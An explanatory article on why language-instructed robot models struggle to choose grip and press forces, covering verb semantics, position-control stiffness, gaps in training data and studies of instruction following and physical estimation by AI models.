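# How robots that follow language decide how hard to press, grip and push

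## What does an instruction leave unsaid about force?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually build one on top of a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. The VLA model serves as the robot's policy, meaning that it chooses the next action from what the robot observes. People instruct these robots in ordinary sentences, which seldom specify how much force to use.

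The verb "press" covers pressing a doorbell, pressing the lid onto a plastic food box and pressing a thumb into bread dough. All three are short, straight movements, but they call for different forces. The doorbell needs a few newtons, while the lid may need several tens before it snaps shut. Dough gives way under almost any force, and the right amount depends on whether the cook wants a dimple or a flat sheet. An amount that the task requires but the instruction does not state is an unspecified magnitude.

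### Force, torque and wrench

The newton (N) is the unit of force. A 100-gram apple resting on a palm pushes down with about 1 N, and a litre of water with about 10 N.

Grip force is how hard the fingers squeeze a held object. Applied force is how hard the hand, or the object in it, pushes on something else, as when a sponge wipes a table. A robot can get one right and the other wrong. It might hold the sponge securely but barely touch the table. The grip must also suit the load. If two fingers hold an object of mass *m* from opposite sides, it slips unless 2*μG* ≥ *mg*, where *G* is the grip force of each finger, *μ* the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². With *μ* at 0.5, a half-kilogram object needs about 5 N from each finger. If the surface is wet and *μ* drops to 0.25, each finger must supply about 10 N.

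Torque, the turning effect of a force, is the force multiplied by its distance from the axis, measured in newton-metres (N·m). A push of 20 N at the end of a 15 cm spanner gives 3 N·m. To put the same torque on a jar lid with a radius of 3 cm, the hand needs 100 N of friction around the rim, so a tight jar needs a hard grip as well as a hard twist. Roboticists call the three forces and three torques acting at a point a wrench. Robots usually measure it at the wrist.

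### What a verb carries

Some of what an instruction leaves unsaid about force depends on its verb. "The boy hit the window with a ball" and "the boy broke the window with a ball" look alike, but Fillmore (1970), in *The grammar of 'hitting' and 'breaking'*, showed that the two verbs belong to classes with different grammar. For example, "the window broke" is good English and "the window hit" is not. The "hit" verbs describe contact, often forceful, while the "break" verbs describe a change in the object. Levin (2009), in *Where Do Verb Classes Come From?*, gives a test for this difference in meaning. One can say that rocks hit the windshield but luckily did no damage, but the sentence contradicts itself if "broke" replaces "hit".

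Levin's list of "hit" verbs runs from "tap" and "stroke" to "pound" and "whack". These verbs indicate relative force to some extent, since a tap is lighter than a whack. But each verb covers a range of forces, and none specifies an exact amount.

The general distinction between manner and result verbs comes from *Reflections on Manner/Result Complementarity* (Rappaport Hovav and Levin, 2010). Manner verbs, such as "wipe" and "push", describe a way of acting. Result verbs, such as "break" and "open", describe a change that the action brings about. They argue that each verb has only one of these kinds of meaning built in. Their tests are clearest in an earlier talk, *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution* (Levin and Rappaport Hovav, 2008). "I just wiped the table, but it's still dirty" makes sense, so the meaning of "wipe" doesn't include becoming clean. One can clean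 a dress by soaking it, pouring bleach over it or saying "abracadabra", so "clean" doesn't specify a particular action. They define a result as change along a scale, which is an ordered set of values such as temperatures, and a manner as change that no single scale captures, such as the arm and leg movements of jogging.

Neither kind of verb gives an amount of force. But a result verb specifies the end state, so a robot that can see whether the door is open can tell whether it pushed hard enough.

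Linguists dispute how cleanly verbs divide into those that encode manner and those that encode result. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden, in *Manner and Result in the Roots of Verbal Meaning*, argue that some verbs encode both, and Mima (2025), in *Various Explanations for Manner/Result Complementarity*, reviews rival accounts of why the division exists. Levin and Rappaport Hovav treat "cut" as a hard case. "Cut the rope" entails that the rope ends up severed, while "cut at the rope" entails only that someone works at it with a blade. "Clean" shifts in a similar way, since a person can clean a room and leave it as dirty as before. These shifts matter more for robots than the theoretical dispute does, because a designer cannot always tell from the verb alone whether a command has a defined end point. The dispute changes little about force, because even a verb that encoded both manner and result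 would not specify how much force to use.

Talmy (2000), in *Force Dynamics in Language and Cognition*, analyses sentences in terms of two opposing forces: the Agonist, which is the thing the speaker is attending to, and the Antagonist, which opposes it. In "the shed kept standing despite the gale", the shed is the Agonist and is stronger than the gale. In "the log kept lying on the incline because of the ridge there", the log tends to roll, but the ridge is stronger and holds it in place. Talmy's diagrams mark the stronger of the two with a plus sign and record nothing else about strength. A listener likewise learns whether a force was enough, but not how far it exceeded or fell short of what was needed.

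*Event structure, conceptual spaces and the semantics of verbs* (Warglien, Gärdenfors and Westera, 2012) instead uses vectors, which are arrows with a direction and a length. In its model, every event has a force vector, which is the cause, and a result vector, which is the change in the object. When Oscar pulls a sledge uphill, his pull is the force vector and the sledge's change of place is the result vector. The two point in different directions because gravity and friction oppose his pull. In Gärdenfors (2019), the manner verbs of the older distinction refer to force vectors and the result verbs to result vectors.

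Two features of the model matter for robots. The first is the range of forces a verb can cover. Warglien and colleagues hold that a verb's meaning is a convex region of vectors, so any vector between two members is also a member. If a 2 N nudge and a 50 N heave against a door, in the same direction, both count as pushing, then so does every force in between. "Push" therefore covers a wide range of magnitudes without specifying which one to use.

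The other feature is the counterforce. Pushing a door *open*, in Warglien and colleagues' terms, is the subset of door-pushing in which the force exceeds the resistance of the door:

*F* > *C*

The verb phrase gives the inequality, and the value of *C* depends on the door. According to the paper, people often do not know *C* and assume a typical value. The paper conjectures that verbs in human languages keep force and result separate because the link between them depends on outside resistance and is hard to learn. Anyone training a robot to open doors faces the same difficulty.

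The verb "press" specifies very little. In *Hitting the nail on the head*, Goldschmidt and Zwarts (2016) class its German counterpart as a "force verb", along with those for hitting, pulling, rubbing and kicking. By their definition, such a verb can describe one object exerting a force on another, "however light", without necessarily causing a change.

### A program that learned "push" and "shove"

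Computer scientists encountered the problem of unstated force in the 1990s. Bailey's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *When Push Comes to Shove* (1997), modelled how a learner might acquire verbs for hand movements and then act on them. *Modeling Embodied Lexical Development* (Bailey, Feldman and colleagues, 1997) describes the model briefly. A simulated human figure moves an object on a tabletop, and an informant labels each movement with a verb. The program stores the movement as a set of features, including the motor routine (sliding or depressing), the posture of the hand, the motion of the elbow and the acceleration. Each sense of a verb is a set of probability distributions over those features.

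At first the program treats every labelled example as a separate sense. It then merges similar senses as long as merging raises the product

*P*(*L*) × *P*(*T* | *L*)

where *L* is the lexicon and *T* the training examples. The first factor favours a small lexicon, the second a lexicon that fits the examples.

The paper illustrates this with four uses of "push". Two slides with accelerations of 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale merge into one sense. A slow press with the index finger, as on a doorbell, becomes a second sense. The fourth use, a slide with an acceleration of only 2, joins the first sense, and acceleration now varies so much that the program stops treating it as part of what "push" means. "Shove", by contrast, keeps high acceleration, and "yank" has high force while "pull" has medium force.

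So the program did learn a coarse level of force from words, but Bailey and colleagues point out that the force a shove requires also depends on the weight of the object, which the speaker does not mention. To slide an object of mass *m* at acceleration *a* over a table with friction coefficient *μ*, the hand must supply *F* = *m*(*a* + *μg*). The same instruction to shove, carried out at the same acceleration of 4 m/s² with *μ* at 0.3, takes about 3.5 N for a half-kilogram box and about 35 N for a five-kilogram box.

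Bailey's program had the object's weight in a separate record of facts about the scene, but a robot in a kitchen has to estimate it. The evidence for the program is also slight by present standards. In the only test the paper reports with numbers, a simplified version correctly labelled 22 of 25 simulated movements as "push", "pull" or "slide", which differ mostly in direction.

Later robotics work kept the linguists' distinction but sometimes left out force. In *Skill Generalization with Verbs*, Ma, Lam and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise 14 verbs, including "push", "pull" and "open", from images of simulated objects in motion. It averaged 76.69% accuracy on kinds of object absent from its training. A search procedure then looked for the object movement that the classifier scored highest for a given verb, and the result could go to a robot's motion planner. Ma and colleagues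 distinguish verbs by start state, end state and the paths of the object and arm. This is enough to describe "open", but for both a stiff oven door and a loose cupboard door it gives only a path, not how hard to pull.

### Omission, vagueness and relativity

"Press the lid" has no amount in it at all. This is omission, and the remedy is to get a value from somewhere else.

Adding "hard" helps a little but introduces vagueness, because the word has no sharp boundary. If 40 N is a hard press on a lid, then surely 39 N is too, and no single step down seems to mark where "hard" stops applying, although 1 N is plainly not hard. In practice, this is the smallest of the problems, because most tasks tolerate a range of forces. A value from the middle of what people would accept will usually work.

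The relativity of "hard" is a bigger problem than its vagueness. How much force counts as hard depends on the object, and a hard squeeze for an egg would be a feeble one for a bolt. If a programmer defines "hard" as 40 N, the word is no longer vague, but the robot still breaks the egg. It needs knowledge about eggs that a more precise definition of "hard" cannot supply.

People make up for what words leave out about force partly through physical contact. In *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025) describe a physical therapist who tells a patient "I will lift your leg gently". The patient cannot know how gentle that is until the therapist starts to lift.

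### Four ways to fix the amount

When a verb doesn't specify how much force to use, the amount can come from a number, an adverb, the object or the outcome that ends the action. How much each contributes depends on the verb.

| | Number | Adverb | Object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | "Press with 5 N" settles the size of the force | "Lightly" means light for this object | Doorbell, lid and dough differ widely | Only from context: a ring, a snap, a thickness |
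| **Break** | Too low a number defeats the command | "Gently" cannot take the force below the breaking point | Strength, shape and where the hands hold it | The object comes apart |
| **Tighten** | Common in workshops, as a torque | "Firmly" narrows the range | Thread, material and seal set the limits | The joint holds and nothing strips |

Numbers are the clearest source of information about force, but the least common in speech. The main exception is torque, since a car manual may specify about 110 N·m for a wheel nut. Even a number doesn't fully describe a force. Tejwani and colleagues describe force by its magnitude, direction and duration, and "press with 20 N" gives only the magnitude.

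In Goldschmidt and Zwarts' analysis, the adverb "hard" directly specifies the magnitude of the verb's force vector. They also observe that a speaker can no longer modify the force in a sentence that states its result. Of the German equivalents of "Maria hit the nail" and "Maria hit the nail into the wall", they find that only the first allows such a modifier. This may be because the nail and the wall determine how hard the blows must be once the nail has to go in. The restriction is grammatical, so someone with thin plaster can still sensibly ask a robot to drive the nail in with light taps.

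The object and the outcome do most of the work in everyday commands, and the three verbs part ways here. "Break" sets a minimum:

*F* ≥ *F*<sub>break</sub>

The verb "break" sets a minimum force, the force needed to break the object, but no maximum. A biscuit crushed to crumbs is still broken. If the cook wanted two neat halves, the upper limit comes from the cook's purpose. The minimum depends on how the object is held as well as what it is made of. For example, a stick resting on two supports snaps under a smaller push in the middle when the supports are further apart.

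"Tighten" usually comes with limits on both sides:

*τ*<sub>hold</sub> ≤ *τ* ≤ *τ*<sub>damage</sub>

Here *τ* is the torque on the cap or screw. If it is too low, the bottle leaks, and if it is too high, the thread strips or nobody can open the bottle again. Strictly, "tighten" entails only that the cap ends up tighter than it was. The limits come from what caps and screws are for, and they are conventional enough that English has a word, "overtighten", for exceeding the upper limit.

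"Press" on its own requires only some force (*F* > 0), but context can narrow the range. A doorbell's switch closes at one force and its casing cracks at a much higher one, and any force in between will ring the bell. A snap-on lid resists more and more and then suddenly gives, and a robot could use that sudden give as a signal to stop. Dough has no such threshold. Its final thickness depends on how hard the hand presses and for how long, so a robot has to watch the dough, or else know the recipe and the dough quite well.

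### When a default fills the gap

A robot has to use some force even when it has none of this information. In a hand-written system, the programmer picks a default. *PĀŅINI* (Debnath and Choudhury, 2026) defines a grammar of robot actions with eight rules for handling objects, including approach, grasp, lift and place. The grasp rule sets a default grip force of 5 N, which an explicit value in the plan overrides. The rule has no slot for an adverb or an outcome.

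The object doesn't make a difference either, although the grammar could allow for it. The approach rule has two versions, and the more specific one applies when a tool is involved, lowering the approach height from 10 cm to 8 cm. A second grasp rule for fragile things could work the same way, but the catalogue has only one grasp rule. Its rule for rotating a tool has a default angle of 90 degrees and no torque, so a screw would get a quarter turn whether it was loose or already tight.

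If each finger squeezes with 5 N and *μ* is 0.5, this default holds about half a kilogram by the friction formula above. It would let a full litre carton slip and could crush a raspberry. Debnath and Choudhury do not present 5 N as a recommendation; their experiments concern the geometry of movements and the design of robot bodies. But anyone who thinks the figure is wrong can easily find it in the rule and change it, whereas a VLA model's habitual force is spread through its learned weights, and no programmer chose it.

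## Why do standard models use similar force whatever they are told?

Most VLA models output only positions, and the robot exerts force when an object stops it from reaching them. The amount of force depends partly on a value an engineer set in the robot's controller, and partly on the positions the model learned to command from its training data. That data seldom links words to amounts of force.

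### From instruction to contact

A recent example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence. If a user types "press the lid", the model receives that text, up to four camera images and the angles of the robot's joints. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7*, it then outputs 50 future commands, each giving either joint angles or a position and orientation for the hand. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer set. Most of the company's robots run at 50 commands a second, so they switch every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A simple controller drives the motors towards each position, and no step in this process measures or specifies force.

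Engineers call this position control. The commands specify where the robot should move, and it exerts force only when something blocks its way. To push the lid down, the model has to command a position below the lid's surface. *Contact Harness* (2026), a system in which a VLM directs a robot arm through tasks such as inserting connectors, relies on the same effect. It may command a position beyond the surface, and the arm presses against the surface because it cannot reach that position.

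### Stiffness times distance

The controller acts like a spring stretched between the hand and the commanded position. Its stiffness, *K*, is how much force it adds per unit of distance between the two. It also has damping, *D*, which resists motion. Along the direction of the push, the force is

*F* = *K*(*x*<sub>c</sub> − *x*) − *Dv*

where *x*<sub>c</sub> is the commanded position, *x* the actual position and *v* the speed of the hand. Once a hard surface has stopped the hand, *v* is zero and the damping term disappears. What remains of the distance is *d*, the depth of the commanded position beyond the surface:

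*F* = *K* × *d*

Suppose the model commands a position 15 mm below the top of the lid. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the hand presses with 2,000 × 0.015 = 30 N, which may well snap the lid shut. With a stiffness of 200 N/m, it presses with 3 N and the lid stays open. The instruction, the images and the model's output are the same in both cases, so the difference in force comes entirely from the engineer's choice of *K*.

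The same formula gives the force of each finger in a grip. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of whether robots damage what they handle, uses a stiffness of 1,000 N/m per finger, so every millimetre of blocked travel adds 1 N. When the simulated Panda gripper is told to close fully, each finger moves towards the centre line. A bolt 10 mm wide stops each finger 5 mm short, so each finger presses with 5 N. An egg 44 mm wide stops each finger 22 mm short, which would produce 22 N, but the motor can supply only 20 N. The same command therefore squeezes the egg four times as hard as the bolt because the egg is wider.

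These figures assume a rigid object. A soft one gives way, which shortens the distance left between the hand and its commanded position. If the object has a stiffness of its own, *K*<sub>o</sub>, the two act like springs in a row:

*F* = *d* × *K* *K*<sub>o</sub> / (*K* + *K*<sub>o</sub>)

If the object's stiffness is 1,000 N/m, the 30 N in the example falls to 10 N and the 3 N falls to 2.5 N. The engineer's choice then matters less, but still changes the force fourfold.

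Park and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the stiffness they had chosen. They took recorded grasps from ten public models in one simulator and recalculated the forces with half and double the stiffness, keeping every command the same. At the original setting, the robots finished the task without damaging the object in 13.5% of attempts. Halving the stiffness raised this to at most 24.9%, and doubling it lowered the rate to 3.6%. Because the forces were recalculated from recordings, the results leave out any slips that a weaker grip would have caused.

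Real grippers often work in a similar way. The code released with BridgeData V2, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, converts the gripper command into a target position for the fingers, and the motor pushes in proportion to their remaining distance from it, up to a limit. According to Park and colleagues, the datasets used to train the models they tested do not report the grip forces in the demonstrations.

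Position control also reacts badly when the object moves. In the lid example with the stiffer setting, a lid that shifts 15 mm away from the hand receives no force, and one that shifts 15 mm towards it receives 60 N until the model issues new commands. *ForceVLA2* (2026) disturbed robots mid-task and found that VLA models without its force control were slow to follow the new position and failed to keep stable contact.

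*CR-VLA-Force* (2026) still sends predicted positions to an impedance controller, which makes the robot behave like a spring and damper with chosen stiffness and damping. Other systems don't leave the force to a fixed stiffness. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) has a VLM reset the stiffness and damping about every half second, *Tactile-VLA* (2025) turns a target force into corrections to the commanded position, and *Opt2VLA* (2026) outputs force commands that increase as prompts go from "gentle" to "strong".

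### The first touch

The formula *F* = *K* × *d* describes a steady push. When the hand first lands, the surface also has to stop a moving mass, and that can take much more force. If a mass *m* arrives at speed *v* on a surface of stiffness *k*, and the surface absorbs all the energy of motion, then ½*mv*² = ½*ks*², where *s* is how far the surface gives. The peak force is *ks*, so

*F*<sub>peak</sub> = *v*√(*mk*)

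A 2 kg hand landing at 0.1 m/s on a surface with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m hits it with a peak force of about 20 N. At half the speed, the peak is 10 N. So a robot on the soft setting might still hit the lid with 20 N, even though it ends up pressing with only 3 N.

Damping doesn't change the steady force, but it slows the approach and absorbs energy, so the hand is less likely to bounce. Too much of it makes the robot sluggish. The engineer chooses the damping too, and a common compromise is *D* = 2√(*mK*), the smallest value at which a spring-like system settles without oscillating. For a 2 kg hand, that is about 126 N·s/m at the stiffer setting and 40 N·s/m at the softer one.

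The model does control the speed of approach, through the spacing of its successive commands, and it controls *d*. In principle it could respond to "press hard" by increasing *d* from 15 mm to 20 mm, which at 2,000 N/m would raise the force from 30 N to 40 N. That takes some precision, since a 5 mm error in the camera-based estimate of the surface changes the force by 10 N. More importantly, the model has to learn that "hard" goes with deeper commands, and it can learn this only if its training data contain examples of it.

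### What the training data leave out

Many training pipelines reduce the gripper's position to two labels, open and closed. A model trained on these labels can learn when to close the fingers but gets no examples of closing them partway around something fragile. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that the models they tested sent mostly near-open and near-closed commands for both eggs and walnuts. Although the labels explain a uniform grip, they wouldn't explain a uniform push, because arm positions usually stay continuous in the data and the depth of a press can vary.

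For pressing and wiping, a bigger problem is that most demonstrations have only one instruction for the whole episode (a recording of a task from start to finish). Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *FineVLA*, gathered 972,247 episodes from ten public datasets and found that most had only a short description of the goal, such as "pick up the cup". The original instructions averaged 9.3 words in the 47,159 episodes they selected for closer work.

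An instruction such as "press the lid" stays the same while the force rises from zero to tens of newtons and falls again, and it stays the same across demonstrators. Suppose one person drives the hand 5 mm past the lid's surface, another drives it 25 mm, and both recordings are labelled "press the lid". A model that predicts the average will command 15 mm. A model that samples from the range will press lightly on some attempts and hard on others, regardless of how the user words the instruction.

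Ai and colleagues describe this averaging as a general danger of mixing demonstrations in different styles. To address it, they label each episode by speed, quality, mistakes and type of control, but not by force.

Finally, the instruction may be redundant. If every training image with a lid in it comes with "press the lid", a model can do well without reading the text. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put this as an inequality:

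*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

Here *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* the action and *v* the image. The left side measures how much information the instruction adds about the action beyond what the image shows. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known. When the image fully determines the instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be too, and the model has nothing to learn from the words.

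Lian and colleagues trained models without instructions to see how often this happens. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, a model trained this way succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions. The results were also close on three of the four task sets in LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. In those three sets, each scene has only one task. In the fourth, LIBERO Goal, the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. There the model trained without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the one trained with them.

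The 97.4% matters as much as the 9.8% because it shows that a standard VLA model does use the instruction when its training leaves no other way to succeed. Similar data for force would include many episodes with the same lid, some labelled "press gently" and others "press hard", in which the demonstrators matched their force to the instruction.

The evidence that models ignore their instructions is weaker when the data is more varied. On two large collections of real demonstrations, including BridgeData V2, prediction error was 0.13 for the model without instructions and 0.08 for the model with them. Lian and colleagues call these comparable, though the first is more than 50% higher. In a simulator with unfamiliar scenes, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model had a success rate of 55.2%, so it was evidently using the text to some extent.

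### Instructions about how to act

A robot can follow an instruction at two levels, which *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) calls "what" and "how". At the "what" level, the robot picks the right task, for example when told to "put the carrot on the plate". At the "how" level, it adjusts its movement to the instruction, for example when told to "grasp the carrot by its green end". The study comes from the South Korean university KAIST and has the same first author as *ManiPhysicsBench*.

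The researchers tested five models on four pick-and-place tasks with a simulated WidowX, a small robot arm. Three were general VLA models (π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T), and two had training meant to improve instruction following (InstructVLA and LangForce). Whenever a model failed, a VLM generated a one- or two-sentence correction from the video, such as to move the gripper further right before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and judged that 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

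Each failed episode then ran again from the same starting point in three versions. The first changed only the random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices. The second kept the old seed and added the correction to the instruction. The third added an inverted correction, with left swapped for right, before for after, and so on. A model that acts on the meaning of the correction should do best with the correction and worst with its opposite.

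None of the models did. The general models had failed 390 episodes. A new seed rescued 28.2% of them, the correction 12.8% and the inverted correction 11.8%. The two instruction-following models had failed 294 episodes, of which a new seed rescued 11.2%, the correction 6.8% and the inverted correction 3.4%. The correction rescued more of these episodes than the inverted correction, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

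The new seed might have given the plain retry an unfair advantage, so Park and colleagues also ran the corrections with that seed. Across all five models, the corrections rescued 10.8%, still far below the 20.9% for retries. With the old seed, adding a neutral sentence that only urged the robot to follow the instruction and succeed rescued 19.7%, so extra text was not in itself the problem. The corrections changed what the robots did, but not reliably in the way the words described.

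Advice given during the task did not help either. When a VLM monitored the robot and gave advice only after it detected a failure, the general models' success rate went from 69.4% to 68.2%. When the VLM gave a new instruction for each step, success fell to 56.5%. Some of that advice may have been wrong, since the VLM had to judge each situation as it happened.

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was having one instruction per episode. They divided the demonstrations in BridgeData V2 into segments and had a language model describe the movement in each in a sentence, which gave 272,662 sentences for 43,771 episodes. They then retrained all five models with these sentences added, and trained a control version of each on the original instructions alone. To test whether the robot now followed the words, they compared its paths under opposite corrections. A model that ignores direction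 words would pass this test about half the time.

| Version of the five models | Rescued by a new seed | Rescued by a correction | Rescued by an inverted correction | Moves in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20.9% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 53.5% |
| Retrained, original instructions | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Retrained, segment-level instructions | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 84.4% |

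The retrained models also made larger movements. In the median episode, the gripper went 1.74 cm further in the stated direction when the model was given the correction than when it was given the opposite, compared with 0.15 cm for the controls. The demonstrations had not changed, so the difference came from the added sentences. But moving the right way did not consistently lead to finishing the task, and simply retrying rescued slightly more episodes than giving a correction.

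Ordinary tasks are a poor test of this ability because a robot can often complete them without following the advice. The researchers therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a set of three tasks in which only the instruction contains the necessary detail. In one, a transparent barrier invisible to the cameras blocks one side of a carrot, and the robot is told which side is open. In the others, the instruction specifies which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on.

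No model ever followed the barrier instruction, and the gripper passed over the barrier in every successful episode. On the grasping and placing tasks, a model that ignored the instruction would match it 50% of the time. The models retrained on segments followed it in 35.3% and 44.4% of their successful episodes. Park and colleagues attribute this to the new sentences, most of which (83.5%) mention a direction of motion, while few mention the end of an object or the far side of a towel. The models had learned little beyond the kinds of advice in their training.

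SIMPLER-IN tests paths, grasp points and placement. Neither it nor the rerun experiments measured force, so any conclusion about "gently" or "firmly" is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Force may well be harder to learn than direction, because a move to the left is plain in the recorded positions, while a harder press may appear only as a few extra millimetres of *d*. The language model wrote the segment sentences from descriptions of movement such as "closing the gripper", which did not include how hard the gripper squeezed. The study also covers only one simulated robot doing short tasks, with a limited form of retraining.

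### When wording does change the manner

Other experiments have had more success with manner. Hu and colleagues collected short instructions and also produced detailed ones for their 47,159 selected episodes. A VLM drafted the detailed instructions and people corrected them. The final versions averaged 96.8 words and covered ten aspects of a task, including which arm acts, how it approaches and which way it rotates an object.

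Hu and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures of short and detailed instructions and tested them on a real two-armed robot. Paired trials used nearly the same scene but changed one detail of the instruction. The robot could score up to 100 points, with credit for partial completion. An equal mixture gave higher scores than short instructions alone for approach direction (78 against 60), rotation direction (86 against 76) and choice of arm (64 against 60). The average over all seven familiar tasks was 62.7 for the equal mixture, 54.4 for detailed instructions alone and 49.9 for short instructions alone. They suggest that the short instructions keep the goal clear and resemble what users type.

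Some of this gain may come from the demonstrations rather than the wording, because the detailed instructions were paired with selected representative episodes and the short ones with the full collection. The robots had also been trained on 50 demonstrations of each task. When the instruction combined an arm and a bowl that had never gone together in training, the score rose only from 0 to 10. This agrees with the KAIST finding that models learn to follow advice about how to do a task when the training data contain that kind of advice, but none of the ten aspects is force.

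LangForce, the training method from Lian and colleagues, tries to get more out of existing instructions. During training, the model processes each example in two ways, once with the instruction hidden from the part that plans the action and once with it visible. The method rewards a high value of

log *p*(*ℓ* | *a*, *v*) − log *p*(*ℓ* | *v*)

which is large when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does. An action that would suit any instruction in that scene earns nothing. The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks. With real vegetables, a robot picked and placed the right one in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the same model without the method.

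Those tests are about choosing the right object. LangForce was also one of the five models in the KAIST study, where its public version moved in the stated direction only 48.0% of the time, no better than chance. The method also cannot recover information that the data lack, so it cannot learn to link force words to actions if no instruction in the training set mentions force. Lian and colleagues themselves see more ambiguous scenes in the data as the fundamental solution.

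Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, bypassed the instruction and changed the model's internal activity directly. Certain layers of a VLA model add up many fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation that depends on the input:

output = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *w*<sub>*i*</sub>

Each vector *w*<sub>*i*</sub> favours certain words in the model's vocabulary. The researchers picked vectors that favoured words related to "fast" or "slow" and set their activations to a fixed number while the model ran. In simulation, the "fast" vectors produced movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" ones, although the effect varied widely with the settings.

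They also tested a real robot arm, after training its model on 120 demonstrations at various speeds with no speed labels. The "slow" vectors shortened the commanded steps, but the "fast" ones gave about the same result as no intervention. Adding a descriptive word to the prompt had a weaker effect than changing the activations. During these speed measurements, the arm carried out only the unmodified commands while the researchers recorded what the modified model would have commanded at each moment, so the arm never performed a whole task at the slower speed.

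Still, it suggests that a model can contain a usable notion of "slow" that the prompt barely activates. Halving the hand's speed halves the peak force on impact, according to the formula for the first touch. It doesn't change the steady force, because a slower hand with the same target position, 15 mm below the lid, ends up pressing just as hard.

The labels in π0.7 offer a simpler way to control speed. Ai and colleagues calculated each episode's speed from the length of the recording and added it to the model's text input, so they could ask for a fast performance when running the robot. Without the labels for speed, quality and mistakes, the model completed fewer tasks per hour. A label for force could work in the same way, but it would require a sensor on the robot or a reliable record of *K* and *d*, not just the length of the recording.

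## Do language and vision models know how much force a task needs?

The demonstrations used to train most VLA models include few force measurements, but the VLMs inside these models have also learned from text and pictures in which eggs crack and stuck lids need a hard twist. If the VLMs have learned how much force a task needs, a robot could get that amount from them.

Knowing how much force to use can mean ranking, estimating or reading force from video. Ranking means identifying that an egg needs a lighter grip than a brick, while estimating means putting the egg at about 1 N and the brick at about 50 N. Reading force from video means determining, for example, whether a hand pulled a drawer with 5 N or 25 N. A model can be good at one of these and poor at the others, and only an estimate gives the controller a number.

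### What tests of physical common sense ask

Many tests of physical common sense don't require estimating quantities. In *PIQA* (2019), each question states an everyday goal and two ways of reaching it, and the model picks the more plausible one. Because the language models of the time lacked basic physical knowledge, the paper concluded that training on text alone limits what models can learn about the world. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the format to more than 100 languages. NEWTON, by Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), has about 160,000 question-and-answer pairs on physical reasoning, also in text.

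*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) added images and video. Its 10,002 items cover topics such as the properties of objects and the relationships between them. People score about 95%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored around 60%. In February 2026, before GPT-6 came out, GPT-5 led Wizwand's leaderboard *Physical Perception on PhysBench* with 64.4. On *TriPhysBench* (2026), a newer test of physics problems based on video, Gemini 3.6 Flash did best of six models, averaging 0.50 out of 1 for correct answers.

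Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked models for numerical answers in *QuantiPhy*, a set of 3,355 questions. One question gives the diameter of some billiard balls, 57.4 mm, and asks how fast the orange ball is moving one second into the video. A model could in principle use the diameter to work out how many millimetres each pixel covers, then measure the ball's speed. On a 100-point scale with credit for near misses, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 53.1 and people, who had to judge by eye, scored 55.6. The project's leaderboard lists no model newer than ChatGPT-5.1.

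To test whether the models were measuring, Li and colleagues multiplied the quantity given in the question by factors from 0.001 to 700, which changes the correct answer by the same factor. On a subset of 161 questions, ChatGPT-5.1's score dropped from 56.1 to 15.4, because models tended to keep answering with ordinary sizes and speeds. Without the video, it still scored 39.0, so a good part of the score came from knowing what is typical. *QuantiPhy* covers size, speed and acceleration, but the same tendency would matter for force, since a typical value fails on an unusually heavy or slippery object.

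### DeliGrasp: from guessed properties to a grip

An early attempt to put this knowledge to work on a robot avoided asking for a force directly. Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024), in *DeliGrasp*, gave GPT-4 a short description of an object and had it estimate three properties: the mass *m*, the coefficient of friction *μ* and the spring constant *k*, meaning the object's stiffness. The language model then wrote a short program that set the grip force at the smallest value that prevents slipping:

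*F* = *mg* / *μ*

Here *F* is the combined force of both fingers. The gripper closed in small steps, adding force in proportion to *k* at each step, and stopped when it sensed a contact force of *F*.

For an "empty paper cup", GPT-4 estimated a mass of 10 g and a friction coefficient of 0.4, which gives a force of 0.25 N. For a "paper cup filled with water", it estimated 250 g and 0.6, which gives 4.1 N. The cups weighed 3.6 g and 106 g. Both mass estimates were more than double the actual values, but GPT-4 correctly gave a higher estimate for the cup described as "filled with water".

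Xie and colleagues tested the method on 12 objects, from a 0.8 g paper aeroplane to a 900 g bag of rice, with ten grasps each. The robot held the object without letting it slip or damaging it in 80% of grasps. Closing the gripper with its full 16 N succeeded in 28.3%, and the best of four older methods that adjust the grip by sensing succeeded in 55%. When GPT-4 chose the force directly, without first estimating the object's properties, the robot succeeded in 70%.

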